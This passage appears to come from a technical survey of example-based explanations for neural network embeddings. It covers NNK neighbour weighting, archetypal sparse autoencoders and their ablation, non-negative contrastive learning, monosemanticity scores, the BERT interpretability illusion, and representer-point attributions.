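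Shekkizhar and Ortega apply this rule to one neighbour after another and conclude that NNK builds a polytope around the input and disconnects exactly the points outside it. But the pairwise rule is not exact with three or more neighbours. For example, suppose the input is at (0, 0), its neighbours are at (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.9, 0.9), and the similarity at distance 1 is 0.9. The third neighbour is on the input's side of both planes, yet its weight is zero. The other two have weights of about 0.50 each, and their mixture has a similarity of 0.91 to the third neighbour, more than the input's own 0.84, so giving the third neighbour any weight would increase the error. The bandwidth matters here too, because the third neighbour gets a positive weight if the similarity at distance 1 is below about 0.03. The planes help explain why the lists are short, but the fit determines which neighbours are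 on them.

The user's choice of k matters less than in ordinary nearest-neighbour methods because redundant neighbours drop out. When Shekkizhar and Ortega raised k on 1,000 points from a noisy Swiss roll, the number of connections per point levelled off.

### Predicting from the listed examples

The weights can also replace a network's output layer. *DeepNNK* (Shekkizhar and Ortega, 2020) rescales the NNK weights to sum to one and adds them up by class to get a prediction. The weighted examples fully explain this prediction, but they explain the original network only where the two classifiers agree.

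On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, DeepNNK with a large network classified 97.3% of the test images correctly, about as many as the original output layer. With a smaller network, its error fell slightly as k grew, while the error of distance-weighted nearest neighbours rose. This fits the geometry, since ordinary nearest-neighbour methods use all k neighbours, including redundant ones. The neighbour lists also exposed near-duplicate images in the data.

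On average, fewer neighbours had non-zero weight for computer-generated images, and for adversarial images altered imperceptibly to fool a classifier, than for real photographs. Shekkizhar and Ortega suggest that the generated and adversarial images fall in regions that few training images span. A short list of neighbours is easy to read, but it may also be a sign that the training data provide little information about the input.

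Bolević, Brajović and colleagues (2026), in *GraphNNK*, applied the same idea to NCI1, a collection of chemical compounds represented as graphs. They trained a graph neural network and then replaced its output layer with NNK, starting from 50 candidate neighbours. In one comparison at the network's best checkpoint, accuracy rose from 77.9% to 82.7%, but at the end of training NNK was generally less accurate than the original layer. Because the gain depends on when training stops and comes from a single data set, it is weak evidence that NNK improves accuracy. Bolević and colleagues describe the lists of neighbours as sparse but give no average length. They also counted any weight above 10⁻¹⁰ as non-zero, so even an average length could include examples with no noticeable effect.

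A still simpler method, EBE-DNN, gives each of the k nearest neighbours a weight of 1/k and predicts the most common label. Dong, Boström and colleagues (2025) tested it in *Obtaining Example-Based Explanations from Deep Neural Networks*, using embeddings from all 20 convolutional layers of an image classifier. With embeddings from suitable layers, ten examples were enough to match the network's accuracy on CIFAR-10, and changing k had little effect.

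Ten examples may be enough to predict an input's label but not to reconstruct its embedding. If all ten neighbours of a cat image show cats, a majority vote gives the right label even when the average of their embeddings is far from the input's. In experiments by Crabbé and colleagues, nearest-neighbour reconstructions got worse as the number of neighbours, K, grew, which might never change the majority vote. Label accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how many examples are needed to reconstruct an embedding.

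The choice of layer mattered much more than k. On CIFAR-10, layers 16 and 19 gave about the same accuracy as the full network, but accuracy dropped sharply at layer 15. On handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, the middle layers did best and sometimes beat the full network. Someone who picks the best of 20 layers by test accuracy will overestimate the method's accuracy, so the layer should be chosen using separate data.

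The layer also changes what the examples have in common. For a photograph of a blue car, Dong and colleagues found that early layers retrieved images with similar colours, and middle layers retrieved cars with a similar front. The deepest layers retrieved vehicles that sometimes looked quite different, and at layer 15 the retrieved images included several other classes. Anyone explaining an embedding by examples should therefore report which layer it comes from.

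### Two perfect explanations that disagree

Even with a fixed corpus and layer, several lists of examples may reproduce the same embedding. Crabbé and colleagues give an example in which h₃ is the midpoint of h₁ and h₂. An input at 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ is also at 0.5h₁ + 0.5h₃. If h₁ and h₂ are one unit apart, the anchored distance penalty is 0.19 for the first list and 0.06 for the second, so minimizing it would select the closer pair, h₁ and h₃.

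They prove that every mixture is unique if no corpus embedding is an affine combination of the others, meaning a weighted sum whose weights add up to one but may be negative. A corpus can meet this condition only if it has at most one more example than the embedding has dimensions. Their embeddings have 50 dimensions, so the limit is 51 examples, but they used 100 and 1,000. *The Polytopal Neural Network* (Wedenborg, Nørskov and colleagues, 2026) proves uniqueness under a slightly stricter condition, for a network that learns its own reference points instead of relying on a user's corpus.

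Economists face the same problem in the synthetic control method, which might compare a state that adopted a new policy with a weighted average of states that did not. Abadie and Shang (2026) show in *Synthetic Control* that the best weights are unique if the adopting state lies outside the convex hull of the comparison states and the comparison states are in general position. If it lies inside the hull, many weighted averages can match it exactly. Abadie and Shang choose the one whose members are closest to the adopting state on average, which is the same criterion as the anchored penalty.

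A distance penalty may not single out one explanation. Suppose the input lies at the centre of a square, with class A examples at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and class B examples at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Giving each A example a weight of one half reproduces the input exactly, and so does giving each B example a weight of one half. All four examples are equally far from the input, so the penalty is the same for both solutions. A reader would conclude that the input is a typical A or a typical B depending on which solution they saw. The residual is zero in both cases, so it does not reveal the ambiguity.

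Every corner is at a squared distance of 2 from the centre, so for both lists the anchored penalty and the variance of the examples are 2. Any blend of the two lists does equally well, so class A's share of the weight can be anything from 0 to 1. All four corners lie on one circle, so the Delaunay theorem does not determine which blend to use. *Synthetic Controls for Experimental Design* (2021) notes that a distance penalty guarantees unique weights only if the points are in "general quadratic position", which rules out such arrangements.

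An exact square is unlikely in real data, but a near-square is almost as troublesome because a tiny change in the embeddings can reverse the explanation. If the A corners move 1% closer to the centre, their penalty falls to 1.96 and they receive all the weight. The same happens to the B corners if they move instead.

In the last hidden layer, such a conflict implies that the network has made a mistake. The output scores at the centre are the average of the scores at either pair of corners. If the network classified all four corners correctly, the A corners would require it to score A above B at the centre, and the B corners would require it to score B above A. This is impossible, so the network must misclassify at least one corner or score the two classes equally there. Showing the network's predictions for the listed examples next to their true labels would help a reader notice this. A conflict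 need not imply a mistake in earlier layers, or when it concerns a property that the network does not predict, such as the hospital a patient came from.

Limiting the list to K = 2 examples forces SimplEx to choose one diagonal of the square, although its objective favours neither. Adding a small penalty on the sum of squared weights instead gives each corner a weight of one quarter. NNK with a Gaussian kernel also weights the four corners equally, because its solution is unique for distinct examples and must therefore respect the symmetry of the square. The angle-based kernel in DeepNNK does not guarantee a unique solution when the number of candidates exceeds the number of embedding dimensions by more than one.

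Equal weights make the input harder to name, but they correctly show that it lies between the classes. A user who prefers short lists could instead calculate each class's smallest and largest share across all lists with nearly the same error. A range of 0.9 to 1 for class A would support naming the input after that class, but a range of 0 to 1 would not.

For inputs outside the hull, the best list can be unique and still depend on an arbitrary choice of scale. Suppose two corpus examples have embeddings (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the input has embedding (1, 1). The best weights are 0.5 and 0.5. If we multiply the first coordinate by three everywhere and divide the corresponding output weights by three, the network makes exactly the same predictions, but the best weights become 0.9 and 0.1. In a study of California's tobacco-control programme, Abadie and Shang found that changing the importance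 given to each characteristic could move the best match to any of 226 faces of the hull, each with its own set of comparison states. Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation in the training data before fitting would at least make the weights independent of the scale the network uses for that coordinate.

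## Ablations and measurements on neural network dimensions

I-KDR learns its dimensions from a fixed kernel and at most a few thousand examples. Neural networks learn from far more data, usually without any constraint that would make their dimensions readable. Some researchers have therefore built new dimensions from data points after training, while others have kept activations non-negative during training. In later tests, researchers removed these constraints to measure their effect, and checked whether similar-looking examples are a good guide to what a dimension means.

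### Dictionary directions made from data points

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites a network's embedding h in a larger set of dimensions, only a few of which are active for any input. An encoder computes activations z_i ≥ 0, and a decoder uses them to rebuild the embedding:

ĥ = Σ_i z_i d_i

Each d_i, called a dictionary direction, is a list of numbers as long as h. Training brings ĥ close to h while keeping most activations at zero. One common version, TopK, keeps only the K largest activations. Researchers hope each new dimension responds to a single concept, whereas a network's own neurons often respond to several unrelated ones.

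Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025) show in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* that an SAE can reach zero reconstruction error without any of its dimensions matching a true concept. They also give an example with two concepts, whose embeddings are (1, 0) and (0, 1). One SAE dimension responds equally to both concepts and the other to neither, so the decoder rebuilds both embeddings as (½, ½). Training can get stuck there because the gradient of the error is zero, even though the error itself is not.

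If many dictionaries fit the data about equally well, the random start may decide which one training finds. In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs four times on the same image embeddings, changing only the random seed. They matched directions from different runs one to one to maximize the average cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. For TopK SAEs on DINOv2, a vision network, the average was 0.54. They interpret a value near 0.5 as roughly half the concepts surviving a rerun, but the same average would also arise if every direction had changed moderately.

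Their archetypal SAE puts the simplex constraint on the example weights of each direction:

d_i = Σ_s w_is h_s, with w_is ≥ 0 and Σ_s w_is = 1

Here h_s is the embedding of training example s, so every direction lies in the convex hull of the data. The idea comes from archetypal analysis, which Cutler and Breiman introduced in 1994. It describes each data point as a weighted average of archetypes, which are weighted averages of data points. The idea also draws on convex matrix factorization, which builds its components from non-negative combinations of data points.

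A vision network produces an embedding for every patch of every image, so Fel and colleagues had more than 250 million embeddings per pass through the data. They therefore replaced the data points with 32,000 cluster averages. A relaxed version also lets each direction move a limited distance outside the hull. On DINOv2, this version had a stability of 0.927 and explained 89.3% of the variance in the embeddings, compared with 0.542 and 89.5% for TopK. Convex matrix factorization was about as stable, at 0.933, but explained only 55.5% of the variance. The constraint thus seemed to make SAEs stable while barely reducing the variance they explained.

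Archetypal SAEs still explain less about a dimension than I-KDR does. They have no locality penalty, so a direction can be the average of two unrelated clusters. More importantly, the example weights determine only the decoder's direction d_i. A separate encoder, which the constraint doesn't apply to, computes the activations, so a user who knows that a direction was built from pictures of rabbit ears can't tell from that alone which inputs activate the dimension. In I-KDR, the weights define the activation on every input.

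Fel and colleagues also tested whether SAEs recover known objects. They made collages of four different objects, drawn from sets of 9 to 20, and gave the SAE as many dimensions as there were objects. For each object, they found the dimension and threshold that best predicted whether it was present. On DINOv2, these predictions were right 95% of the time for the archetypal SAE and 81% for TopK. If all objects appear equally often, a detector that never fires is right 56% of the time with 9 objects and 80% with 20. The archetypal SAE clearly learned something about the objects, but TopK may have learned little about many of them.

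### Switching the constraint off

*Ablating Archetypes* (Brzozowski and Chung, June 2026) traced the gain in stability to initialization instead. The archetypal SAE starts each direction at one of the cluster averages, and every run uses the same averages, so two runs have identical dictionaries before training begins. Standard SAEs start each run from different random directions.

To separate the effect of the constraint from that of the starting point, Brzozowski and Chung removed the projection onto the convex hull and the limit on how far directions could move, but kept the starting point. They used DINOv2 embeddings of rabbit photographs, from an example published by Fel and colleagues, and one layer of Pythia-160m, a small language model. They measured the average cosine distance between matched directions, so lower values mean greater stability.

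| Version | Distance, vision | Distance, Pythia | R², vision | R², Pythia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard SAE, random start | 0.433 | 0.200 | 0.573 | 0.937 |
| Archetypal SAE, constraint on | 0.243 | 0.170 | 0.542 | 0.758 |
| Archetypal SAE, constraint off | 0.068 | 0.112 | 0.570 | 0.914 |
| Standard SAE, started from cluster averages | 0.068 | 0.112 | 0.570 | 0.914 |

Removing the constraint made the dictionaries more stable and improved the reconstruction. The last two rows are identical because they are two implementations of the same model, so they count as one result. With the same starting point, the constraint more than tripled the distance between runs in the vision experiment.

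Brzozowski and Chung then trained two archetypal SAEs on Pythia from different random starts and tracked the distance from directions in one run to the nearest direction in the other. This distance should shrink if the model reliably finds the same dictionary. After 50 million tokens, it had fallen from about 0.88 to about 0.35 for the archetypal SAE, compared with about 0.17 for the standard SAE. The constraint slowed convergence, even though both archetypal runs still used the same cluster averages.

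They also found that cosine similarity is inflated when all embeddings share a large average component, because any two vectors near the data will then point in roughly the same direction from the origin. The average cosine similarity between cluster averages was 0.30 for the rabbit photographs and 0.36 for Pythia, and subtracting the mean embedding reduced both to almost zero. Fel and colleagues write that they standardised their data, which would have removed the effect, but Brzozowski and Chung found no such step in the public code. The figures in the table come from centred data.

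The ablation covers one class of images and one layer of one language model, with untuned default settings. When archetypal runs on Pythia started from the same point, the distance stayed at zero for all 50 million tokens, yet the table gives 0.170 for the same kind of model. The two experiments used different texts, training lengths and distance measures, which may explain the gap.

Even so, the ablation is strong evidence that the stability came mostly from the shared starting point. Agreement between runs is evidence about the data only if the runs start from different points. This also applies to refitting I-KDR to check its dimensions. Brzozowski and Chung leave open whether the constraint has other benefits, such as the better recovery of objects in collages. A standard SAE started from the cluster averages would be the right comparison for that question too.

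### Non-negativity and rotation

Non-negative activations have better support, and the reason is geometric. Contrastive learning trains a network without labels by making the embeddings of two altered copies of an image similar and those of different images dissimilar. The usual losses depend on the embeddings only through inner products. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Non-negative Contrastive Learning*, point out that such a loss cannot distinguish an embedding from a rotated version of it, because for any rotation R

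⟨Rf(x), Rf(x')⟩ = ⟨f(x), f(x')⟩

Suppose all cats have the embedding (1, 0) and all dogs (0, 1), so that each dimension stands for one animal. Rotating both by 45° gives (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). The first dimension now contrasts cats with dogs, and the second is the same for both. The rotation does not change the loss, so nothing in training favours the more readable embedding. I-KDR's between-class term has the same weakness because it also consists of inner products, but the simplex constraint rules out most rotations.

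Wang and colleagues set negative activations in the network's final output to zero. This rules out the 45° rotation in the example, because it would make one activation negative. More generally, they assume that images belong to hidden classes, such as breeds of dog, which may be finer than the labels. If the network has one dimension per hidden class, an ideal solution gives image x the activation P(c|x)/√P(c) in the dimension for class c. This activation is positive only if the image could belong to that class.

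This solution is unique, apart from the order of the dimensions, if every hidden class has at least one image that belongs to it alone. Such an image has a single non-zero activation, so rotating its embedding gives a multiple of one column of R. The rotated embedding must be non-negative, so the column must be too. With one such image per class, all of R is non-negative. Its columns are also perpendicular, so no two can be positive in the same row, and R can only reorder the dimensions.

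Without such images, some rotations are still possible. If the only embeddings are (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8), any rotation of up to 36° in either direction keeps them non-negative. Among the CIFAR-10 photographs, the minimum number of active dimensions per image was two. Wang and colleagues consider the condition approximately met.

The measure of readability was the class consistency rate, which is the share of images activating a dimension that belong to the most common class among them. It was higher with non-negative activations than in the ordinary version on all three image datasets tested. About 90% of each image's activations were zero in the non-negative version, compared with none in the ordinary version. In a separate comparison on CIFAR-10, an ℓ1 penalty set only 0.03% of activations to zero, compared with 70% for the non-negative version, and gave lower accuracy.

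Wang and colleagues estimated how much information about the image each dimension carries that the others lack, and found that not every dimension improved. The estimate for the best dimension rose from 0.009 to 0.074, but the average over all dimensions rose only from 0.0047 to 0.0048. Some dimensions are therefore likely to be clear, but many will be weak.

The headline accuracies come from the layer beneath the non-negative dimensions. Like most work on contrastive learning, the paper discards the last few layers, which produce those dimensions, before testing a classifier. A linear classifier on the layer underneath was right 69.4% of the time on ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, compared with 68.7% for ordinary contrastive learning. On CIFAR-100, the corresponding figures were 59.7% and 58.6%. At the final output, the two methods were about equal on CIFAR-100, at 53.7%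 and 53.6%, so non-negativity itself had almost no effect on accuracy there. However, classifying with the readable dimensions instead of the layer underneath lowered accuracy by six points.

*Rectified LpJEPA* (Kuang, Dagade and colleagues, 2026) lets users control how many activations are zero. The method also makes the embeddings of two views of an image similar, but it pushes the activations towards a chosen distribution, such as a bell curve with all negative values set to zero. Moving the centre of the curve changes the share of zeros. Its predecessor, LeJEPA, used an ordinary bell curve in many dimensions, which is the same in every direction and so leaves the rotation of the embeddings undetermined. Setting negative values to zero removes that symmetry.

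| Method, on ImageNet-100 | Non-zero activations (%) | Accuracy, final dimensions (%) | Accuracy, layer underneath (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary contrastive learning | 100 | 77.9 | 83.4 |
| Non-negative contrastive learning | 0.9 | 76.9 | 82.6 |
| LeJEPA | 100 | 79.5 | 84.8 |
| Rectified LpJEPA, mild sparsity | 69.4 | 80.4 | 84.7 |
| Rectified LpJEPA, strong sparsity | 1.0 | 71.9 | 82.7 |

In these experiments, non-negative contrastive learning was slightly less accurate than ordinary contrastive learning, whereas Wang and colleagues found a small gain. The effect on accuracy seems small and seems to depend on the set-up. When about 1% of activations were non-zero, the older non-negative method kept five points more accuracy in its final dimensions than the new one. On CIFAR-100, the accuracy of Rectified LpJEPA fell steeply only once about 95% of activations were zero.

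A sparse dimension can still be hard to interpret. For example, a dimension that responds to only 1% of images can respond to unrelated ones, such as a cat, a lorry and a ship.

### Activation purity

The class consistency rate is one version of activation purity. Weight purity describes the examples that make up a dimension, while activation purity describes the inputs that it responds to. For non-negative activations, it can be defined as

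max_q Σ_{t in class q} f_i(x_t) / Σ_t f_i(x_t)

One measure is the largest class's share of the dimension's total activation. The class consistency rate instead counts all active inputs equally, however weak their activations. A third option uses only the ten or so inputs with the highest activations.

These versions can identify different classes, even for a dimension built from a single class. Suppose all of a dimension's weight lies on photographs of Anna, so its weight purity is 1. Its activation is 0.9 on each of 10 photographs of Anna and 0.3 on each of 100 photographs of Ben, who looks slightly like her. The activations total 9 for Anna and 30 for Ben, so the activation purity is 0.77 and the top class is Ben. Ben also has the largest share of active photographs, 0.91, but the ten highest activations are all on photographs of Anna.

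Many weak responses can therefore outweigh a few strong ones. The problem is worst for dimensions with a Gaussian kernel, because their activations are never exactly zero and every input counts as active. With I-KDR, it makes sense to set a threshold first. In the example, a threshold of 0.5 would leave only Anna's photographs. A report should state the threshold and the number of inputs above it, because a dimension that responds to a single input is perfectly pure by definition, as is one built from a single example.

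### The monosemanticity score

Activation purity needs labels, which most large collections lack. Pach and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, proposed a score that uses the similarity of images instead. A second network, the reference encoder, embeds every image, and s_nm is the cosine similarity between images n and m. The activations of the dimension under study are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, giving ã_n. The monosemanticity score is the average similarity over pairs of different images, with each pair weighted by ã_n ã_m:

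MS = Σ_{n≠m} ã_n ã_m s_nm / Σ_{n≠m} ã_n ã_m

The published formula divides by the number of pairs instead of the total weight. Under that formula, a dimension that responds fully to 1% of images and not at all to the rest could score at most 0.0001. Since Pach and colleagues describe a weighted average and report scores up to 1 for very sparse dimensions, they presumably divided by the total weight.

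In this form the score is closely related to I-KDR's locality penalty. Let p_n be the share of the total activation that falls on image n, and let V be the penalty's double sum with these shares in place of the example weights. If we scale the reference embeddings to length one, the squared distance between two images is 2 − 2s_nm, and

V = (1 − Σ_n p_n²)(1 − MS)

For two images with equal activations and a similarity of 0.9, MS is 0.9 and V is 0.05. This V equals the locality penalty for two examples with equal weights and the same similarity. When a dimension responds to many images, Σ p_n² is close to zero, so MS is almost exactly one minus the variance V.

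However, I-KDR does not optimise this score. The score depends on the inputs that activate a dimension, rather than those that make it up, and on similarity as measured by a separate network. A low locality penalty therefore doesn't guarantee a high score. Leaving out pairs of an image with itself helps, because a dimension that responds to only one image then has no score instead of a perfect one. A dimension that responds to two near-duplicates still scores close to 1.

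Pach and colleagues used the score to compare SAE dimensions with the original neurons of CLIP, a network trained on images and their captions. The best original neuron scored 0.01 in every layer they tested. In an SAE with no more dimensions than the original layer, the best dimension scored between 0.57 and 0.86, depending on the layer and the type of SAE. With 64 times as many dimensions, the best scored 1.00, partly because there were more dimensions to pick from. Typical scores peaked at four times the original width, and at 64 times they were lower than with no widening.

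The rescaling may exaggerate the gap between SAE neurons and original neurons. Images that don't activate an SAE neuron have a value of zero, so they don't count toward its average. An original neuron takes positive and negative values. If its activations range from −1 to 1, an image with an activation of 0 is rescaled to 0.5. The neuron's score is then an average over nearly the whole collection, even if the images that activate it most strongly all show parrots. Scoring positive and negative activations separately would be fairer.

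People mostly agree with the score when two dimensions' scores are far apart. Pach and colleagues showed 71 participants the 16 most activating images for each of two dimensions and asked which set's images looked more alike and focused on one thing. The majority choice matched the score for 79% of 1,000 pairs. Agreement rose from 56% when the scores differed by less than 0.1 to 94% when they differed by 0.8 to 0.9.

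Similarity scores depend heavily on the reference encoder. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (Filus and Pokuciński, 2026) found that two images have an average similarity of 0.52 under CLIP but only 0.07 under DINOv3, a newer version of DINOv2. A dimension that responds equally to every image would get these same scores. The chance correction for purity also works here, with the average similarity as the baseline. It changes a CLIP score of 0.60 to 0.17 and a DINOv3 score of 0.30 to 0.25, which reverses their order.

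Filus and Pokuciński instead measure how similar two images are by how much their sets of active SAE dimensions overlap, which requires no reference encoder. One DINOv3 dimension responded to a mixture of animals, textures, boats and food. Its monosemanticity score was about 0.3, higher than that of a more coherent dimension, but the overlap measure ranked it lower. The overlap measure relies on the other dimensions of the same SAE, so if those mix concepts, two unrelated images can share many of them and count as similar.

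Inputs can also be close in one sense and unrelated in another. *What's in an Earth Embedding?* (Betti, Ricke et al., 2026) studies networks that turn a latitude and longitude into an embedding. It calculates the monosemanticity score in two ways, using either the visual similarity of images taken at each place or the inverse of the geographic distance between places. Some SAE dimensions were local in both senses, such as one for rainforest in the Amazon basin. Another responded to both farmland and desert within a compact region, the Middle East and the Horn of Africa. A penalty on geographic distance would favour that dimension, even though a reader who saw only its images would struggle to name it.

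### Examples that suggest a different meaning in each data set

The measures above, apart from the geographic one, treat a dimension as readable if its most activating inputs belong together. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* that this test can fail. They used BERT, a language model that turns a sentence into an embedding with 768 dimensions, and found the ten sentences in a data set that most activated a given dimension. For dimension 221, the top sentences in questions from the website Quora asked about the meaning of songs. In passages from Wikipedia, the top sentences described historical events and mostly began with a date. In novels, they described characters pulling things out of bags and pockets.

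Bolukbasi and colleagues repeated the test with 25 randomly chosen dimensions and four data sets totaling about 625,000 sentences. On average, the annotators found 2.5 distinct patterns per dimension across the data sets. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the lists for BERT's own dimensions, 82% of the lists for random directions in the embedding space, and 14% of the lists of randomly drawn sentences. So a coherent list of top examples is not evidence that the model uses that dimension for a concept.

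Two properties of the embeddings explain most of this. First, each data set occupies its own region of the space, which a classifier could easily distinguish from the others, so the kind of sentence that lies furthest along a direction differs between data sets. Second, nearby sentences resemble each other. The sentences at the edge of a region are often neighbours, so they share a topic even if the direction is unrelated to it. Among Quora questions, the 1% most distant from the others supplied 48% of all the top activations, though the illusion persisted without them.

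Locality therefore makes dimensions easier to read but also helps cause the illusion. I-KDR's locality penalty favors lists of similar examples, so their similarity isn't evidence that the dimension is meaningful. But I-KDR with a Gaussian kernel is less prone to the illusion, because its activation on an input can't exceed the input's highest similarity to an example on the list. A Wikipedia sentence unlike all the song questions would get a low value. Activations along a straight direction in BERT have no such limit. For 38% of the pairs of data sets, the ranges of the ten highest activations overlapped, so the values alone often didn't show that the meaning had changed. Even with I-KDR, a list of the top ten inputs in a new data set should include their activations, since some inputs will rank highest even if all the activations are low.

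Drawing examples from several sources is a partial safeguard. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) studied neurons that help predict a particular next word. It used a text collection assembled from many smaller ones, and each neuron's top examples came from at least two of these, which makes a shared pattern more convincing. An SAE's training data also matter. *FaithfulSAE* (2025) reports that when SAEs were trained on text unlike the language model's own, their dimensions varied with the random seed and carried over poorly to other data sets.

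Random baselines are still hard for newer methods to beat. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built SAEs in which either the directions or the activation patterns were constrained to random values. These scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained SAEs. A high interpretability score for a constrained method therefore means little unless a random version of the same method scores much lower. On artificial data with known concepts, three of four leading SAE designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the concepts, although they explained about 71% of the variance.

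Top examples also don't show what a dimension misses. *DECODE* (2026) discusses feature absorption, in which a dimension seems to follow a concept but has arbitrary exceptions that activate another dimension instead. Suppose a dimension responds to every dog except poodles. All its top images show dogs and its activation purity is 1, yet the name "dogs" wrongly predicts that poodles will activate it. Checking one dimension at a time doesn't expose the problem, because each looks consistent.

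A test that starts from the name would reveal the missing poodles. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) describes the usual automated check, in which one language model writes a description from activating texts and another uses it to predict activations on new texts. A complementary check generates new inputs from the description and measures whether they activate the dimension. For I-KDR, this check would also show whether a name is too broad. New photographs of Anna in varied light would often fail to activate a dimension built from pictures of her lit from the left, so the user would know to add the lighting to the name.

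## Attribution tests: are similar examples the ones that shaped the embedding?

A list of nearby training examples can be used to support two claims. The first is that the input resembles these examples, which anyone can check by looking at them or measuring distances. The second is that these examples shaped the input's embedding, so that it would be different without them. Distances alone can't establish the second claim, because it is about the effect of training.

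An example's contribution to a prediction can differ from the effect of removing that example, even in a tiny model. Suppose we fit a model with a single weight w to two identical examples, each with input 1 and target 1, by minimising the sum of squared errors plus 0.1w². The best weight is 2/2.1 ≈ 0.95. By symmetry, each example contributes half of the prediction for an input of 1, or about 0.48. But if we delete one example and retrain, w falls only to 1/1.1 ≈ 0.91, so the prediction drops by just 0.04, because the remaining example's contribution nearly doubles.

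This matters for explanations built from close neighbours, because they are nearly interchangeable. Deleting one photograph of Anna lit from the left may barely change the embedding if nine similar ones remain, even if deleting all ten would change it a lot.

### Signed weights on training examples

Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, split a classifier's output scores into contributions from training examples. Let h(x) be the embedding of x in the last hidden layer, n the number of training examples, and λ the strength of a penalty on the squared length of the last layer's weights. The score for class c is

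score_c(x) = Σ_s α_sc ⟨h(x_s), h(x)⟩, with α_sc = −(1/2λn) ∂L_s/∂score_c(x_s)

where L_s is the loss on training example s. The proof is short. At the end of training, the gradient with respect to the last layer's weights is zero, so these weights equal −1/(2λ) times the average gradient of the loss. Each example's gradient is a multiple of its own embedding, which gives the formula.

With the usual classification loss, the derivative is the predicted probability of class c, minus 1 if the example belongs to c. A dog that the network assigns a 90% probability of being a dog therefore has a weight proportional to 0.1 in the dog score, and a cat assigned a 30% probability of being a dog has a weight proportional to −0.3. Examples that the network fits badly get the largest weights, and these are often atypical of their class.

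Such examples help find errors in the data. Yeh and colleagues flipped 40% of the labels in a set of car and horse photographs, then checked the examples with the largest weights first. This uncovered about as many wrong labels as influence functions did, an older technique that uses gradients and curvature to estimate how deleting an example would change the loss.

Negative weights also helped explain why a network mislabelled an antelope as a deer. The training images that counted most against "antelope" often showed an antelope next to another animal and were labelled as the other animal. A list of similar images with positive weights would not have revealed this problem.

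But the formula describes the finished model and doesn't predict what would happen if an example were deleted. Under the same kind of formula, the two identical examples above each contribute 0.48, more than ten times the effect of deleting one.

In 2023, Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar extended the approach to other kernels in *Sample based Explanations via Generalized Representers*. The contribution of example s is α_s k(x_s, x), where the weight α_s is the same for every input x and k measures the similarity between x_s and x. They proved that only attributions of this form satisfy five axioms. One axiom requires that an example with no effect on its own prediction have no effect on any other prediction.

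An attribution can satisfy all five axioms without measuring influence. For example, one that gives every training example a weight of 1 and uses a Gaussian kernel on raw pixels satisfies them but ignores the model. A sixth axiom requiring the contributions to add up to the model's output would exclude this attribution in most cases. But the contributions of the two identical examples also meet that requirement, and they greatly overstate the effect of deleting either one.

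Tsai and colleagues also ran a test that does measure influence. For a given input, they removed the training examples with the most negative contributions, up to 10% of the data, and retrained the network. If the attributions are right, the input's score should rise. The table shows this rise, averaged over several amounts of removed data, for small networks that separate two classes.

| Examples to remove chosen by | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Toxic comments | News |
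|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | −0.50 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| Representer points | 2.51 | 1.65 | 0.37 | 0.86 |
| Influence functions | 2.56 | 3.02 | 0.26 | 0.75 |
| Tracked weights, last-layer kernel | 3.44 | 2.26 | 1.34 | 2.14 |
| Tracked weights, gradient kernel | 3.52 | 3.26 | 2.08 | 2.56 |

Tracked weights add up each example's loss derivatives throughout training instead of using only the final ones, which have often shrunk to almost nothing. The gradient kernel, which compares inputs using all the network's layers, did better than the last-layer kernel on three of the four data sets and about equally well on MNIST. So multiplying a signed weight by a similarity can identify groups of examples that matter, but the results depend heavily on the choice of weights and kernel.

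### Why agreement with the class label is not enough

Retraining takes a lot of compute, so many evaluations check labels instead. Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues proposed two such tests in *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations* (2020). In the identical-class test, the top-ranked training example must have the label that the model predicts for the input. For the identical-subclass test, they merged the original classes at random into two large ones and trained a model on the merged labels. The top-ranked example must come from the same original class as the input. For example, if cats, lorries and ships were merged into one class, the top-ranked example for a cat must be another cat.

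They averaged the pass rates over image, text and tabular data:

| Training examples ranked by | Same class | Same subclass |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between raw inputs | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| Distance in the last hidden layer | 0.88 | 0.63 |
| Cosine similarity over all hidden layers | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| Influence functions | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Inner product of loss gradients | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Cosine similarity of loss gradients | 1.00 | 0.75 |

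The distance between raw inputs doesn't involve the model, so it can't show what the model learned from an example. Yet it beat influence functions on both tests and matched the last hidden layer on subclasses. But in the retraining test on CIFAR-10, influence functions did far better than random selection and nearly twice as well as representer points. The networks and exact scores differed between the two studies, but a method can clearly do badly on labels and still find examples that matter.

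The almost perfect class score for the cosine similarity of gradients is partly built in. For logistic regression, a classifier without hidden layers, Hanawa and colleagues show that it equals

cos(r, r') × cos(x, x')

where r is the list of predicted probabilities with 1 subtracted from the entry for the example's label. With two classes, the first factor is exactly 1 if the labels match and −1 if they don't. If the features are never negative, as with pixel brightness, an example with the wrong label can't score above zero. The test then mostly checks that the score has used the labels. On the subclass test, where the model never saw the labels in question, the first factor alone did no better than chance.

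Influence functions and inner products failed for a different reason. They chose the same few training examples for many inputs because those examples had very long gradient vectors. A vector ten times as long as the others outranks them all once its cosine similarity exceeds 0.1. Readers would find such an example a poor explanation of a cat photograph. But long gradients often come from mislabelled or unusual examples, which may really affect many predictions, so the ranking may still have been right about influence.

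Hanawa and colleagues present both label tests as minimum requirements for plausible explanations. They separately test whether a ranking depends on the model by comparing the rankings from a trained network and a randomly initialised one. Distance in the last hidden layer passes this test, but this shows only that the network determines which examples are close, not that those examples shaped the network.

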